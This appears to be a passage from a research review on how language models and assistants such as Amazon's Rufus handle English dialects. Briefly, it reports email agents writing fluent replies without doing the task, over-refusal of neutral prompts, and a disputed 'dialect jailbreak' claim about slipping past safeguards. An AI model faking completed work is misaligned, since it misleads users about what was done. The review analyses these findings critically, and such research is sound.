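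Painter and colleagues also tried rewarding dialect directly. A classifier estimated how many of eWAVE's features each reply contained, and this estimate made up 80% of the reward, with the rest for keeping the meaning. GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, produced the highest feature density. But when a language model judged which of the three alignment methods' outputs was the most dialectal, it chose GRPO's less often than either of the others. In one Northern British reply, decisions "align with me core values", which puts a dialect pronoun into a sentence of corporate prose. Density measures, including the convergence ratio, can't detect that kind of failure.

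### Continuing someone else's text

*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* examines a related behaviour, how models continue someone else's text. It shows that six models favour SAE even after AAE text. The researchers split each AAE tweet and its SAE translation into an opening and a continuation, then compared how predictable the two continuations were to the models.

However, people wrote the AAE tweets while Gemini 3 Flash wrote the SAE versions, and language models tend to assign high probability to machine-written text. Comparing the SAE versions with the dataset's back-translations into AAE, which the same model wrote, would show how much of the preference remains when both texts are machine-written.

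The models' explicit choices were less uniform. When the researchers asked which continuation fitted an AAE opening better, Phi-4 picked the SAE one 59.9% of the time, DeepSeek-R1 picked each about half the time, and Gemma-3 picked the AAE one 63.4% of the time. But in a later test on 2,000 pairs, Gemma-3 picked the AAE one only 42.9% of the time. Chance is not a plausible explanation for a 20-point drop in a sample that large, so the items or the procedure must have differed in a way that affected the result.

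To find out which features trigger the preference, the study adds up the log-probability advantage of the SAE continuation after both openings. Negative concord had the highest total in every model. But this total measures a general preference for SAE, not a failure to match the context, and it grows with the length of the continuation. Negative concord might rank highest only because the sentences containing it are longer or have more nonstandard spellings.

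The researchers could shift the models' choices without retraining them. They averaged the difference between a model's internal activations on AAE and SAE text, then added it at four layers while the model ran. The models then chose AAE continuations after AAE openings 18 to 24 percentage points more often, while their choices after SAE openings changed by less than 3 points. Like the imitation requests, this suggests that the models can use AAE but seldom do.

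### Early evidence from a guessing game

Training can also widen gaps in how well models understand different Englishes. Ryan, Held and Yang (2024), in *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, used transcripts of American, Indian and Nigerian speakers playing a game in which one player describes a secret word and the other guesses it. The model read each transcript up to the correct guess and had to name the word.

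The gap between the groups was about 1 point before alignment and as large as 17.1 points afterwards. In one version of Mistral 7B, supervised fine-tuning raised accuracy by 29.3 points for American speakers, 20.3 for Nigerian speakers and 15.2 for Indian speakers. Preference tuning then changed much less, although in one of the models it further raised accuracy significantly for American speakers alone. The study's largest effects come from supervised fine-tuning, though people often cite it as evidence about preference tuning.

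The small initial gap is weak evidence that the base models treated the varieties equally, because they got only about 5% to 8% right in any variety, which left little room for a gap. Fine-tuning may have created the disparity, or it may have made the models good enough at the game for an existing disparity to show. The transcripts also aren't parallel pairs, since different people played with different clues, so some of the gap could come from how the groups played.

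### Should a model answer in dialect?

A low convergence score isn't a harm in itself. A doctor can answer an AAE-speaking patient in SAE without treating them badly, and suddenly imitating the patient's speech may well be worse.

*Finding A Voice* (Finch, Paek and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence that AAE speakers may not want chatbots to match their dialect. The study used three language models to rewrite the chatbot's turns in 100 dialogues at three strengths of AAE. Twelve university students who regularly speak AAE rated the results. The SAE version scored best on every characteristic, with the largest advantages in trustworthiness and suitability for the chatbot's role. Ratings generally fell as the amount of AAE rose.

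The design allows other explanations. The students judged finished dialogues between other parties rather than talking to the chatbot themselves. In each dialogue, only the chatbot used AAE and the other party wrote standard English, which is the opposite of convergence. The strongest versions also relied on respelling, with more than three pronunciation changes per turn, and some students remarked that the models tended to sound like a young man when the intended character was a middle-aged woman. The students may have disliked a poor imitation of AAE rather than AAE itself.

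In speech, by contrast, Finch and colleagues found with eight raters that a chatbot with an African American voice and SAE wording scored higher than one with a standard American voice on every conversational quality they measured. With a little AAE added to its wording, it still scored higher on warmth and on similarity to the listener. A voice can signal a community without unusual spelling, which text can't easily do.

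Sandoval, Acquaye and colleagues (2025), in *My LLM might Mimic AAE*, asked 104 Black Americans which variety they would want a language model to use in seven situations. Respondents mostly chose either SAE or an option to switch between the varieties. They leaned towards SAE for email and were more open to automatic matching in text messages. The convergence ratio rewards automatic matching, so a chatbot that followed these preferences by defaulting to SAE and letting users switch would score near zero.

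Language models may write AAE well enough to answer in it. Sandoval and colleagues had 228 Black Americans judge text by people and by language models without telling them which was which. The judges rated the models' AAE about as authentic as transcripts of real speech and didn't find it mocking or offensive. However, the models' prompts included examples of real AAE, and the models were continuing a person's words, which is easier than giving medical advice in natural AAE.

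An unrequested preference for SAE is harder to defend when it changes the user's own words than when it only affects the assistant's reply. If autocomplete or an editing tool turns "Imma stay in my room" into "I'm going to stay in my room", the change goes out under the user's name. The preference is also hard to defend when someone has asked for AAE and the model can't or won't write it. Research on ordinary replies still lacks a study in which AAE speakers bring their own questions, talk to the chatbot directly and can switch the variety it answers in whenever they like.

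## Auditing chat assistants in use

A chat assistant combines a language model with a system prompt (standing instructions that come before every conversation) and often a search tool, a database and filters that block certain replies. Any of these additions can create a dialect gap that the model alone doesn't have, or hide one that it does. Testing only the model can therefore miss faults in the assistant, and outsiders often can't test the model separately because the company keeps it private.

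Harvey and colleagues call a test of the whole product an application audit. It needs requests that people might send to that product, which rules out the tweets used in matched-guise probes. It also needs a definition of quality that fits the user's task. A shopping assistant fails if it won't answer a direct question, but a tutoring chatbot may be right to withhold the answer to a maths problem.

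### Five steps, tried on Amazon's Rufus

Harvey and colleagues' five-step audit procedure requires only the ability to send messages to the assistant. They tried it on Rufus, the shopping assistant in Amazon's US app and website.

1. Choose an assistant and a way to query it. The researchers typed every question into the Amazon mobile app by hand, so the test included Rufus's access to product pages, customer reviews and orders.
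2. Collect realistic requests. Users' own messages would be best, but the team took 30 questions that Amazon had published, some as suggestions and some as examples of what shoppers had asked.
3. Rewrite the requests. Multi-VALUE produced versions in AAE and in Appalachian, Chicano, Indian and Singapore English. Each of these, and the SAE original, then appeared in four forms: unaltered, in lower case, in lower case without punctuation, and with typos as well. That makes 30 × 6 × 4 = 720 questions.
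4. Collect the replies and define quality. A reply was "unsure" if Rufus asked for clarification or said it lacked the information, and "incorrect" if it was factually wrong. For questions about a product, a correct reply had to point to relevant text on the product's page.
5. Compare quality across varieties. The team used paired t-tests, corrected for the number of comparisons.

Rufus gave significantly more incorrect replies to questions in AAE, Indian English and Singapore English than to the SAE originals. It also gave significantly more unsure replies to the Indian and Singapore English questions. The team lists no significant difference for Appalachian or Chicano English, but the Chicano English result is weak evidence because Multi-VALUE left many of those questions unchanged.

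Harvey and colleagues also conclude that typos make the dialect gap worse, but their evidence for this is thinner. Among the questions with typos, the only significant difference they report is that Rufus gave more incorrect replies to questions in Singapore English than to those in SAE, and each variety had only 30 such questions. They also found significant variation across the combinations of dialect and form, but that would appear even if dialect and typos each made replies worse and typos did not widen the dialect gap. A direct test would compare the size of the gap with and without typos. It would also need many more typos, since a single one can change a question completely. For example, Rufus described the TVs' vintage look when a typo turned "OLED TVs" into "Olde TVs".

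### Questions without *is*

Six of the 30 questions were about a particular product, such as "Is this jacket machine washable?" Rufus got these wrong 6% of the time (6 of 108) when they contained a form of *be*, but 69% of the time (25 of 36) when the verb was missing, as in "This jacket machine washable?" In those 25 cases, it searched for other products instead of answering.

This is better evidence than an average gap, which combines the effects of everything Multi-VALUE changed, including its mistakes, and doesn't show which change mattered. In this audit, questions about the same few products failed in the same way when they lacked one verb. The tool's mistakes are an unlikely explanation, because AAE speakers had accepted nearly all of VALUE's examples of this feature. Differences in punctuation or capitals are also unlikely to explain the failures, because every question appeared in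 the same four forms. Anyone with the app could repeat the test in a minute, and Amazon would know what to fix.

Rufus may be treating the jacket question as a new search rather than a question about the page, because without its verb it looks like the keywords shoppers type into a search box. If so, the fault is in how the assistant selects its tools, and a test of the language model alone could easily miss it.

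Dropping *be* had a large effect on the averages. If Rufus had made errors on the 36 questions at the same rate as on the other 108, it would have made about 23 fewer errors. According to eWAVE, dropping *be* is common in AAE and Singapore English but not in the other four varieties. If all 36 questions came from those two, which had 240 questions between them, the missing verb raised Rufus's error rate there by almost 10 percentage points. It can't explain the errors in Indian English.

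The 36 questions are weaker evidence than they seem because they cover at most six products and are probably nine rewrites in four forms each. The verb also wasn't always the only difference, since the published AAE example is "this here jacket machine washable?" These problems can't fully explain a gap of 69% to 6%, but repeating the test with 50 products and changing only the verb would give a more reliable figure.

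*Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* offers some support from a different kind of test, which used exam-style questions and no search tool. It found that three features explain most of the loss of accuracy in several dialects: the missing *be*, *y'all*, and *it* in place of *there*. The missing verb therefore seems to cause problems in more than one way.

### A copy of the assistant

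Typing questions into an app is slow, so Harvey and colleagues also audited a copy of Rufus. They gave GPT-4o-mini a system prompt that someone had posted online as Rufus's, although they couldn't confirm that it was genuine. A program sent this copy 1,620 questions. The copy had no product information, so the team could measure only how often its answers expressed uncertainty.

Like Rufus, the copy expressed doubt more often when questions were in dialect. On identical questions, the two agreed more than 90% of the time on whether to express doubt. But two assistants that rarely express doubt would agree most of the time by chance. If each expressed doubt in a random 5% of its replies, they would agree in 0.95² + 0.05², or 90.5%, of cases. A measure that corrects for chance agreement, such as Cohen's kappa, would show how much the two agree beyond that.

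The copy also couldn't have revealed the problem with missing verbs, because it had no product page to consult and no search to run by mistake. Copies are useful for testing many phrasings with little effort, or for changing one component at a time to see which one causes a gap. Faults in the connection between a model and its tools usually show up only in the real product.

### Email assistants that search and act

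Newer assistants carry out tasks as well as answer questions. In *Lost in the Request*, Chen, Dutt and colleagues (2026) tested whether email assistants still do what users want when the wording changes. They built the assistants from current models and standard tools, so they were testing realistic systems rather than auditing a product on sale.

In the first of three tests, the assistant searched a user's inbox and answered a question from what it found. In the second, it held a conversation and used tools such as a calendar, and succeeded only if it took every necessary action and no wrong one. In the third, it carried out email tasks, and succeeded only if everything ended up exactly as it should. The table shows the change in percentage points for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra. An asterisk marks results significant at the 5% level, without correction for the number of comparisons.

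| Request | Inbox questions | Conversations with tools | Email tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original wording (score) | 92.8% | 52.7% | 90.7% |
| Indian English | −3.9* | −14.7* | −1.9 |
| Singapore English | −2.6* | −8.7* | −7.0* |
| Black South African English | −2.7* | 0.0 | −0.7 |
| Nigerian English | −2.7* | −6.8 | −0.4 |
| Ungrammatical, no dialect | −1.8 | −9.3* | −4.1 |
| Formal | −1.0 | −13.9* | −12.2* |
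| Indirect | −3.2* | −22.4* | −10.7* |
| Concise | 0.0 | −9.0* | +4.1 |

All four dialects lowered accuracy on the inbox questions, where the sample was largest. The results in the other two columns are harder to attribute to dialect. In the conversations, making a request more concise lowered scores as much as putting it into Singapore English, and making it formal lowered them almost as much as putting it into Indian English. There were only 50 conversations, so a loss of 14.7 points amounts to about seven of them.

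Chen and colleagues also ran Multi-VALUE at its maximum setting, and they call the resulting dialect texts a deliberate worst case. A language model checked that each rewrite still asked for the same thing, but people checked only the changes of style. If the checking model misread a dialect sentence, it could have approved a request whose meaning had changed.

Most usefully, the design measures finding an email separately from using it. With the best of three search methods, the right email appeared in the top five results only 0.9 points less often when inbox questions were written in dialect, but accuracy fell by 3.0 points, so most of the loss arose after the search. Long-winded requests showed the opposite pattern with a simple keyword search. The right email appeared in the top five 28 points less often, and accuracy fell by 26 points. Better search would fix that problem but do little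 for dialect.

An assistant can also write a fluent reply without doing the work. When users made formal requests, the share of email tasks in which GPT-5.6 Terra used no tool rose from 0.4% to 12.2%. Chen and colleagues highlight this for style rather than dialect, but auditors of dialect gaps should check for it too, by recording what an assistant did as well as what it wrote.

Models that score higher on the original wording are not necessarily more robust to dialect. GPT-5.6 Terra scored highest on the original wording, but dialect significantly lowered its performance in six of eight comparisons, compared with four for GPT-5.4 mini and none for Kimi-K2.6. These counts are only a rough guide, because a loss that just misses significance may be almost as large as one that just reaches it.

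### How speakers rate the replies

An assistant can answer correctly and still be condescending, which counting errors won't reveal. In *Linguistic Bias in ChatGPT*, Fleisig, Smith and colleagues (2024) therefore asked native speakers to judge ChatGPT's replies. Their study predates the Rufus audit and covers ten varieties: SAE, Standard British English, AAE, and Indian, Irish, Jamaican, Kenyan, Nigerian, Scottish and Singapore English.

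The team took about 50 informal messages in each variety from collections of letters, tweets, text messages and Reddit posts, and had GPT-3.5 Turbo reply to them. Speakers of each variety then rated replies on five-point scales for nine qualities. Compared with replies to SAE and Standard British English, replies to the other eight varieties were on average:

- 25% more demeaning
- 19% more stereotyping
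- 15% more condescending
- 9% worse at understanding the message
- 8% less natural
- 10% more respectful.

These percentages compare average ratings, so the figure for demeaning content doesn't mean that a quarter of the replies were demeaning. AAE speakers were an exception on stereotyping, as they didn't find the replies to them worse. All the figures are for GPT-3.5 Turbo, which is long out of date.

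The study tested GPT-4 only with an instruction to imitate the style of the message, so it is not evidence of the same gaps in GPT-4's ordinary replies, although people sometimes cite it that way. When GPT-3.5 Turbo was given the same instruction, its replies were more stereotyping and showed less understanding than its ordinary ones. GPT-4's imitations showed 10% more understanding than GPT-3.5's but were 18% more stereotyping. Stereotyping increased more for the two standard varieties (39%) than for the other eight (14%), so the gap between the groups narrowed because replies to standard English got worse.

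The messages are natural, but they aren't parallel pairs. The SAE messages were Reddit posts about American cities, while the Indian and Kenyan ones were personal letters. A chatbot's reply to a stranger's letter may well seem more awkward than its reply to a question about restaurants, regardless of variety. Each rater also judged only replies to their own variety, and some groups may rate more harshly than others on a five-point scale. The study is therefore good evidence that many speakers disliked the replies, but weak evidence that dialect was the reason. A study could test this by having speakers of each variety also rate replies to SAE versions of the same messages, without telling them which replies were which.

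Few of the messages were requests for help, either. In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) rewrote 174,000 real requests for writing help at different levels of fluency. Across 34 models, the quality of replies differed substantially between the most and least fluent versions. The models didn't copy misspellings, but their replies reflected the vocabulary and organisation of the request. The study concerns non-native English, not dialect, but its method of systematically changing real requests and judging the finished replies would suit a dialect audit.

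### Do dialect speakers get fewer refusals?

An assistant can also fail its users by refusing requests it should answer. Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, compared how models respond when users state their identity and when they only write in a dialect. They gave two small open models 2,219 unfinished sentences from Wikipedia about gender, race, religion and politics, and asked for a one-sentence response. The instruction either included a short description of the user or was written in SAE, AAE or Singlish without one. Qwen-3-VL-8B never refused, so the refusal rates below are for Gemma-3-12B alone, with 2,201 responses in each row.

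| Instruction | Counted as refusals | Explicit refusals |
|---|---|---|
| States that the user is Black | 28.9% | 7 |
| States that the user is White | 20.7% | 15 |
| States that the user is Singaporean | 18.8% | 6 |
| AAE, no stated identity | 5.4% | 3 |
| SAE, no stated identity | 4.5% | 5 |
| Singlish, no stated identity | 0.8% | 2 |

Haq and Saldías call the low refusal rates for dialect a "dialect jailbreak", meaning that dialect gets users past the model's safeguards. The table doesn't support this for AAE. The model refused AAE users far less often than users who said they were Black, but slightly more often than SAE users, and the comparison with SAE is the one that shows a dialect gap. Only Singlish had fewer refusals than SAE.

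About 98% of the "refusals" were requests for clarification or for the rest of the prompt, and only 38 of 13,206 responses explicitly declined. The researchers count both kinds because either way the user doesn't get an answer. They also argue that confusion can't explain the differences, because the unfinished sentences were the same in every condition. But the instructions differed, and the Singlish one may have made it clearer what the model should do with an unfinished sentence.

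The clearest result is about stated identity. Changing only "White" to "Black" in the prompt's description of the user raised the rate by 8 points. Stating that the user was White had already raised it by 16 points over the SAE instruction, so most of the total increase came with any description at all.

Fewer refusals could mean that dialect speakers get fairer service, that safeguards work less well for them, or that the model hasn't recognised what they are asking about. The refusal rate for AAE shows no advantage over SAE, so it doesn't support the first explanation. The study can't show weaker safeguards, because it contains no clearly harmful requests. The model probably did recognise the topic, because only the instruction was in dialect and the sentence about religion or politics stayed in standard English. Haq and Saldías find that replies to dialect instructions portrayed their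 subjects more negatively, which they take as a sign of weaker protection. But on a scale from 0 to 1, the difference from SAE was only 0.006 for AAE and 0.016 for Singlish, and a more negative sentence about a convicted politician may be more accurate.

Research on other languages shows why the three explanations need separate tests. In *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models (2026)*, GPT-5.2 refused 169 neutral prompts in English and none in Swahili. The Swahili users got better service, since none of the prompts called for a refusal. But if certain English words triggered the refusals, as the study suggests, the safeguard might also miss a dangerous request in Swahili.

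The opposite mistake is to count every harmless answer as a sign of safety. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety (2026)* found that when models had to respond in Igbo or Swahili, only 17.9% of the answers that gave no harmful help were refusals, while 79.2% were deflections or failures to produce a usable answer. *AfriGuard (2026)*, a safety test for African languages, scores an answer as unsafe if it is harmless only because the model misunderstood the request.

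The method carries over to dialects, but these figures don't, because large models understand most AAE far better than they understand Igbo. Auditors would need harmless and harmful requests in both SAE and dialect, and would have to ask the model separately what each request means. The three explanations then predict different results for the dialect versions.

| Explanation | Harmless requests | Harmful requests | Model's account of the request |
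|---|---|---|---|
| Fairer service | Fewer refusals, good answers | As many refusals as in SAE | Accurate |
| Weaker safeguards | Fewer refusals or no change | More harmful answers | Accurate |
| Topic not recognised | More irrelevant answers | Fewer refusals, more irrelevant answers | Wrong |

### What developers report

Developers publish some information about dialect, but often not about the quality of written replies. In *Amazon Nova and our commitment to responsible AI*, Amazon says that it created Multi-VALUE to examine and improve performance in underrepresented English dialects. The same tool produced the questions Rufus got wrong, so Amazon could have found the problem with missing verbs itself, though it may not have run the tool on Rufus.

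Amazon reports how accurately its speech model Nova Sonic transcribes spoken questions in regional varieties such as Indian, British and Australian English. These results measure how well the model handles dialects, but only in transcription, the first stage of a voice assistant. An assistant can still answer a correctly transcribed question badly, as Rufus did with some typed questions.

Developers also pass some of the testing on to their customers. AWS's *Amazon Nova 2 Lite* service card recommends that customers assess performance on their own content for each use. Microsoft's model card for *phi 4* tells developers to evaluate accuracy, safety and fairness before using the model for a specific purpose. This is reasonable up to a point, because the maker of a general model can't know which tools and instructions a customer will add. But a small company that builds a chatbot may have no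 dialect texts and nobody to judge the replies. The model's maker could help by publishing its own paired test requests with the scores for each variety. Amazon built both Rufus and the model beneath it, so in that case the testing isn't split between two companies.

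## Separating dialect from noise, register and tool artefacts

When a model scores lower on the dialect version of a test, the dialect is only one possible cause. The rewrite may have changed the question, any unusual text might have lowered the score as much, or the scoring may work less well on dialect. Researchers have begun to test these explanations one at a time, and the results strengthen the evidence for some dialect gaps and weaken it for others.

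### High similarity doesn't prove equal meaning

Elle, in *The Dialect Tax*, compared embeddings to check whether rewriting had preserved meaning. These work like the word vectors behind VALUE's word list, but for whole texts, so texts with similar meanings should have vectors that point in similar directions. The usual measure is cosine similarity,

sim(x, y) = (x · y) / (‖x‖ ‖y‖),

which is 1 if the vectors *x* and *y* point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. SAE passages and their Multi-VALUE versions averaged above 0.98 in all five dialects tested, while noisy copies and machine translations of the same passages reached at most 0.978. The tweet pairs, in which crowdworkers had written the SAE versions, gave a less tidy result.

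| Text compared with the SAE tweet | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| SAE tweet with 5% of characters replaced at random | 0.956 |
| SAE tweet with random characters inserted at a rate of 5% | 0.951 |
| AAE tweet | 0.92 |
| SAE tweet with 15% of characters deleted | 0.840 |
| Translations into six languages | 0.534 to 0.872 |

Unrelated texts averaged 0.41, so these scores rule out gross mismatches, but they can't show that a particular pair means the same thing. Tweets with random letters in them scored higher than the AAE tweets and higher than any translation. Yet random letters never clarify a tweet and sometimes ruin it, while a good translation keeps nearly all of the meaning.

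The score seems to depend heavily on shared wording. Multi-VALUE leaves most words unchanged, so its output would probably score high even when a small change alters the meaning, as in the refusal that became "I cannot fulfill no request".

Elle also checked whether the embedding model gives higher scores to predictable text. Similarity instead tended to rise with perplexity (correlations of 0.54 for the passages and 0.43 for the tweets). Translations may account for much of this, because most of them were easier to predict than the SAE text and least similar to it. The check rules out one flaw in the measure but doesn't show that it captures meaning.

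These similarities also come from passages and tweets, while the accuracy gap comes from ReDial's reasoning questions. When a test has an answer key, AAE speakers could check it more directly by solving the dialect version without seeing the original. If they reach a different answer, the item is faulty, however similar the two texts look. This check would probably have caught the stray *more* in ReDial's apple-pie problem.

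### Dialect compared with noise

Models might do worse on any text that looks unusual, not just dialect. To test this, Elle gave nine open models (1 to 12 billion parameters) ReDial questions in AAE, SAE versions with character noise, and translations. AAE lowered accuracy by an average of 3.09 percentage points, while the noise and translations lowered it by 0.04 to 1.23 points.

Unpredictability alone doesn't explain the lower accuracy on AAE questions. The typical AAE question had 1.65 times the perplexity of its SAE counterpart. Inserting random characters into the SAE questions gave a similar ratio, 1.58, and deleting 15% of the characters gave a higher one, 2.06. Yet both kinds of noise lowered accuracy less than AAE did.

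However, the losses from noise are suspiciously small. As Elle describes the procedure, it can delete any character, including digits. If a maths problem depends on four digits, all four survive a 15% deletion rate only about half the time (0.85⁴ = 0.52). Accuracy on maths, which makes up a quarter of the test, should therefore have collapsed. Perhaps the noise left the numbers intact in practice, or the models could often answer without them, for instance by choosing among multiple-choice options. If models can answer damaged questions, the test is a weak measure of how well they understand the questions in any variety.

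Character noise also doesn't change the wording, while the AAE speakers reworded almost every phrase and sometimes added explanations or mistakes. GPT-5 Mini's corrections to the SAE questions may also have made the noisy versions easier. The experiment is therefore good evidence that ReDial's AAE versions are harder than SAE with character noise, but not that AAE grammar or vocabulary makes them harder.

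Two controls like those in the reward-model and matched-guise studies would help explain why accuracy falls on the AAE version. One is an SAE paraphrase with as much rewording as the AAE version, and the other is a consistent invented error such as "he am going". If accuracy fell more with AAE than with either control, rewording and unfamiliar grammar in general would be poor explanations.

### Signals inside the model

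Elle also looked for dialect effects in gradients. A text's gradient is the list of small changes to a model's parameters that would make the model predict that text better. If a model learned the same thing from the AAE and SAE versions of a question, the gradients of the two versions should be more alike than those of two different questions. Elle calculated gradients for nine base models, compressed each into 8,192 numbers and compared them by cosine similarity.

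| SAE question compared with | Average gradient similarity |
|---|---|
| A different SAE question | 0.57 |
| The same question, 5% of characters replaced | 0.50 |
| The same question, random characters inserted | 0.47 |
| The same question, 15% of characters deleted | 0.36 |
| Its AAE version | 0.35 |
| The same question, random capitals | 0.34 |
| The same question, alternating capitals | 0.29 |

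Elle concludes that dialect is harder for models to learn from than unrelated SAE text, but its measure seems to respond mainly to the surface of the text. Writing the same question in alternating capitals, which changes no words, produced an even bigger mismatch than dialect did. Two different questions from one benchmark can look alike on the surface, since they may share a layout and stock phrases.

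Gradient similarity was also almost unrelated to accuracy, averaging 0.348 for questions a model answered correctly in both varieties and 0.354 for the rest. Elle trained no models, so the experiment shows how finished models respond to dialect but not how the gap arose in training.

The models' uncertainty while reading followed a similar pattern. Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its predictions for the next token (a word or word fragment). AAE raised entropy by 0.29 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), character noise raised it by 0.22 on average, and translation lowered it by 0.03. AAE looks like noise on this measure too, although it reduced accuracy more than noise did.

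In the models' final layer, the representations of AAE questions were closer to those of the SAE originals than the translations' were, yet accuracy was lowest on AAE. Measuring internal similarity therefore can't replace checking the answers.

### Taking the tokenizer out

A tokenizer cuts text into tokens before a model processes it. Developers build tokenizers from large text collections, so they often keep common words whole and split rarer forms. For example, a tokenizer might keep *building* as one token but split *buildin'* into three. In Elle's comparison, AAE tweets averaged 0.07 more tokens per word than their SAE versions.

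Accuracy doesn't reliably fall as token count rises. Multi-VALUE's Indian and Singapore English texts typically had fewer tokens than the Standard American English originals, yet Singapore English produced the largest losses in the tool's original tests.

To test whether bad token splits caused the dialect gap, Elle split every ReDial question into single characters and left the models otherwise unchanged. If they did, the gap should have shrunk. The accuracy gap narrowed in four of nine instruction-tuned models and widened in the other five. AAE questions still had higher input entropy than their SAE counterparts in 93% of pairs, the same share as with the normal tokenizer.

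A simple classifier could also tell whether a question had been in AAE or SAE from the model's internal state at the point where it gave its answer. The classifier's accuracy was at least 99% with normal tokens and between 86% and 99.6% with single characters. This shows that the models still encoded the difference between the texts. It doesn't show that this information causes errors, because a model could process both versions perfectly and still encode which one it was given.

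The experiment makes it unlikely that bad token splits at inference explain most of the gap. The tokenizer could still contribute, because these models were trained on text split by the normal tokenizer, and any harm from that would remain in their parameters. Nine models are probably also too few to detect a modest narrowing when the gaps are only about 3 points. A stricter test would train two otherwise identical models, one on ordinary tokens and one on characters, and compare their dialect gaps.

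### Formality is hard to hold constant

Noise experiments don't control for register. A dialect text is often more casual than its SAE version, and in the tweet pairs it also contains more swearing. Researchers could try to match the two versions for formality using automatic scores, but they would need to check those scores first.

Kou and colleagues asked an expert panel to compare the formality of 40 pairs of chatbot replies. In each pair, one reply was to a user who wrote AAE, Singlish or Nigerian Pidgin and the other to a user who wrote informal SAE. The panel judged 25 pairs equally formal. In the other 15, a score based on counts of parts of speech matched the panel's choice 9 times, little better than chance. A ranker trained on formal and informal sentences matched it 12 times.

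Even an accurate formality score can mislead in a dialect study. A scorer trained on SAE may rate *ain't* or a missing *is* as informal regardless of context. Adjusting for its score would then remove part of the dialect effect along with the difference in formality. Comparing each dialect item with a casual SAE version avoids this problem. Speakers of the dialect could judge whether the two versions suit the same situation.

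### When the rules and the scorer share a word list

A comparison can fail at the scoring stage even when the texts are perfect. *Metric-Construction Coupling Inflates Measured Synthetic Dialect Recovery*, by Hyojung Han, shows this for Korean. The licence for large collections of Korean dialect speech does not allow researchers to redistribute them, so Han tested how far artificial dialect text could replace them in training.

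Han trained copies of one model, Qwen3.8-27B, on real or rule-made dialect from five regions, then measured how much of the benefit of real data the artificial data had provided:

recovery = (score with artificial data − base score) / (score with real data − base score).

A recovery of 0% means no improvement over the base model, and 100% means that artificial data worked as well as real data. One measure, dialectness, counted known dialect markers in a model's output. Another checked whether those markers belonged to the requested region. With 26,600 artificial examples, recovery was 92.3% for dialectness and 119.3% for region, so artificial data produced a higher region score than real data did.

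The figures were so high because the scoring list contained only forms that the rules could produce. The list for the island of Jeju, for example, had 12,790 markers, all of which the rules could generate. A model trained on the rules' output was therefore scored on the same forms it had been trained to produce. When Han instead compared the generated sentences with sentences by Korean speakers, using overlapping sequences of characters, recovery was 72.4%.

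To test this explanation, Han withheld a fifth of the markers from the rules and used only that fifth for scoring. The base model scored 0.0092 on these markers and the model trained on real data scored 0.0387, so the full benefit of real data was 0.0295. The model trained with the complete rules had a recovery of 91.8%, which implies a score of about 0.0363:

(0.0363 − 0.0092) / 0.0295 ≈ 0.92.

The model trained without the withheld markers had a recovery of 8.1%, which implies a score of only about 0.0116:

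(0.0116 − 0.0092) / 0.0295 ≈ 0.08.

Both models trained on 8,600 artificial examples with the same mix of tasks and regions. They performed about equally well on measures that don't use the marker list.

| Recovery on | Complete rules | Rules without the scored markers |
|---|---|---|
| Dialectness, withheld markers | 91.8% | 8.1% |
| Region match, withheld markers | 101.9% | 25.6% |
| Turning dialect into standard Korean | 64.2% | 67.6% |
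| Identifying a text's region | 71.3% | 73.3% |
| Similarity to a human dialect sentence | 67.9% | 70.2% |

The small rises in the last three rows are no larger than the gaps between training runs that differ only in random seed, so withholding the markers probably didn't help. But it clearly did no harm on those measures, while the marker scores fell sharply.

Neither 91.8% nor 8.1% measures how well the model commands the dialect. The high figure gives a model credit for words it learned from the rules. The low figure tests whether it can produce words that almost never appeared in its artificial training examples, though the other model's real training data could have contained them. The comparison with human sentences is fairer, but it uses one reference per item and so penalises other valid wordings. Han had no speakers judge the output.

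The two training sets shared only about two thirds of their source sentences, so the comparison isn't perfectly controlled. A second sample without the withheld markers gave almost the same result, 8.4%. Endings that could trigger the scorer remained in 2.8% of the training sentences. That leak should raise the low figure, so it is unlikely to explain the collapse.

Han then left the models alone and varied only the scoring list. The overlap between list and rules is

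coverage = (markers on the list that the rules can produce) / (all markers on the list).

If the rules can produce 75 of the 100 markers on a list, the list has a coverage of 0.75. Han rescored the same generated sentences with 200 different lists at each coverage level.

| Coverage | Median dialectness recovery |
|---|---|
| 0 | −54.8% |
| 0.25 | −0.9% |
| 0.50 | 32.8% |
| 0.75 | 58.6% |
| 1 | 84.8% |

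A negative recovery means the trained model used the listed markers less than the base model did. The lowest figures are unstable because they come from lists that barely distinguish the real-data model from the base model, and dividing by a small difference magnifies every error. Still, the choice of list moved the median by 140 points on the same text.

Other studies are open to the same problem. When Oh and colleagues fine-tuned models on their artificial dialogues, accuracy on new one-turn dialogues from the same process rose from about 30% to about 90%. Qwen3-8B gained 19 points on naturally occurring texts. The natural texts may simply contain fewer clues, but some of the larger gain could come from learning patterns specific to the process that generated both the training and the test dialogues. Keeping some features out of training, as Kou and colleagues did with their preference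 pairs, partly guards against this.

### Model judges

Researchers often use language models as judges, since hiring speakers of many varieties is slow and expensive. An early test shows how a reassuring consistency score can hide a bad judge. Faisal, Rahman and Anastasopoulos (2024), in *Dialectal Toxicity Detection*, had three small models rate how toxic statements were in 60 language varieties. The models are now outdated, but the problem with the score isn't. They defined dialectal consistency as

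1 − average of |accuracy in the standard variety − accuracy in a dialect|.

The models averaged 96% on this measure, but their ratings matched human ones only 49% of the time. A judge that is wrong about half the statements in every variety would still score 100% for consistency. The formula also makes ordinary dialect gaps look negligible. A score of 96% means an average difference of 4 points, and GPT-5.5's 3-point gap on ReDial would count as 97% consistency.

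The 49% doesn't measure the judges alone either, because people rated only the English originals and Faisal and colleagues reused those ratings for the translated and rule-generated versions. If a translation softened an insult, a judge that correctly gave it a lower rating would count as wrong.

Oh and colleagues asked models to write in a given dialect and had Claude Sonnet 4 judge the spelling, vocabulary and grammar. The judge could abstain if a reply contained nothing relevant, and abstentions didn't affect the score. Some small models answered in Tagalog when asked for Philippine English, or repeated nonsense, and the judge tended to abstain instead of giving these replies low scores. The models' averages therefore left out their worst failures. The team regards the scores as a rough guide at best, because models have too little knowledge of dialects to judge them.

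How well a model judges replies can depend on the question. Kou and colleagues gave two models the same 84 items as their expert panel. For 44 items, the task was to decide whether a reply contained a particular dialect feature. gpt-oss-20b matched the panel on 43 of these and Qwen3-8B on 34. For the other 40, the task was to decide which of two replies was more formal. The panel saw no difference in 25 of these pairs, but gpt-oss-20b rated only 3 as equal and Qwen3-8B none.

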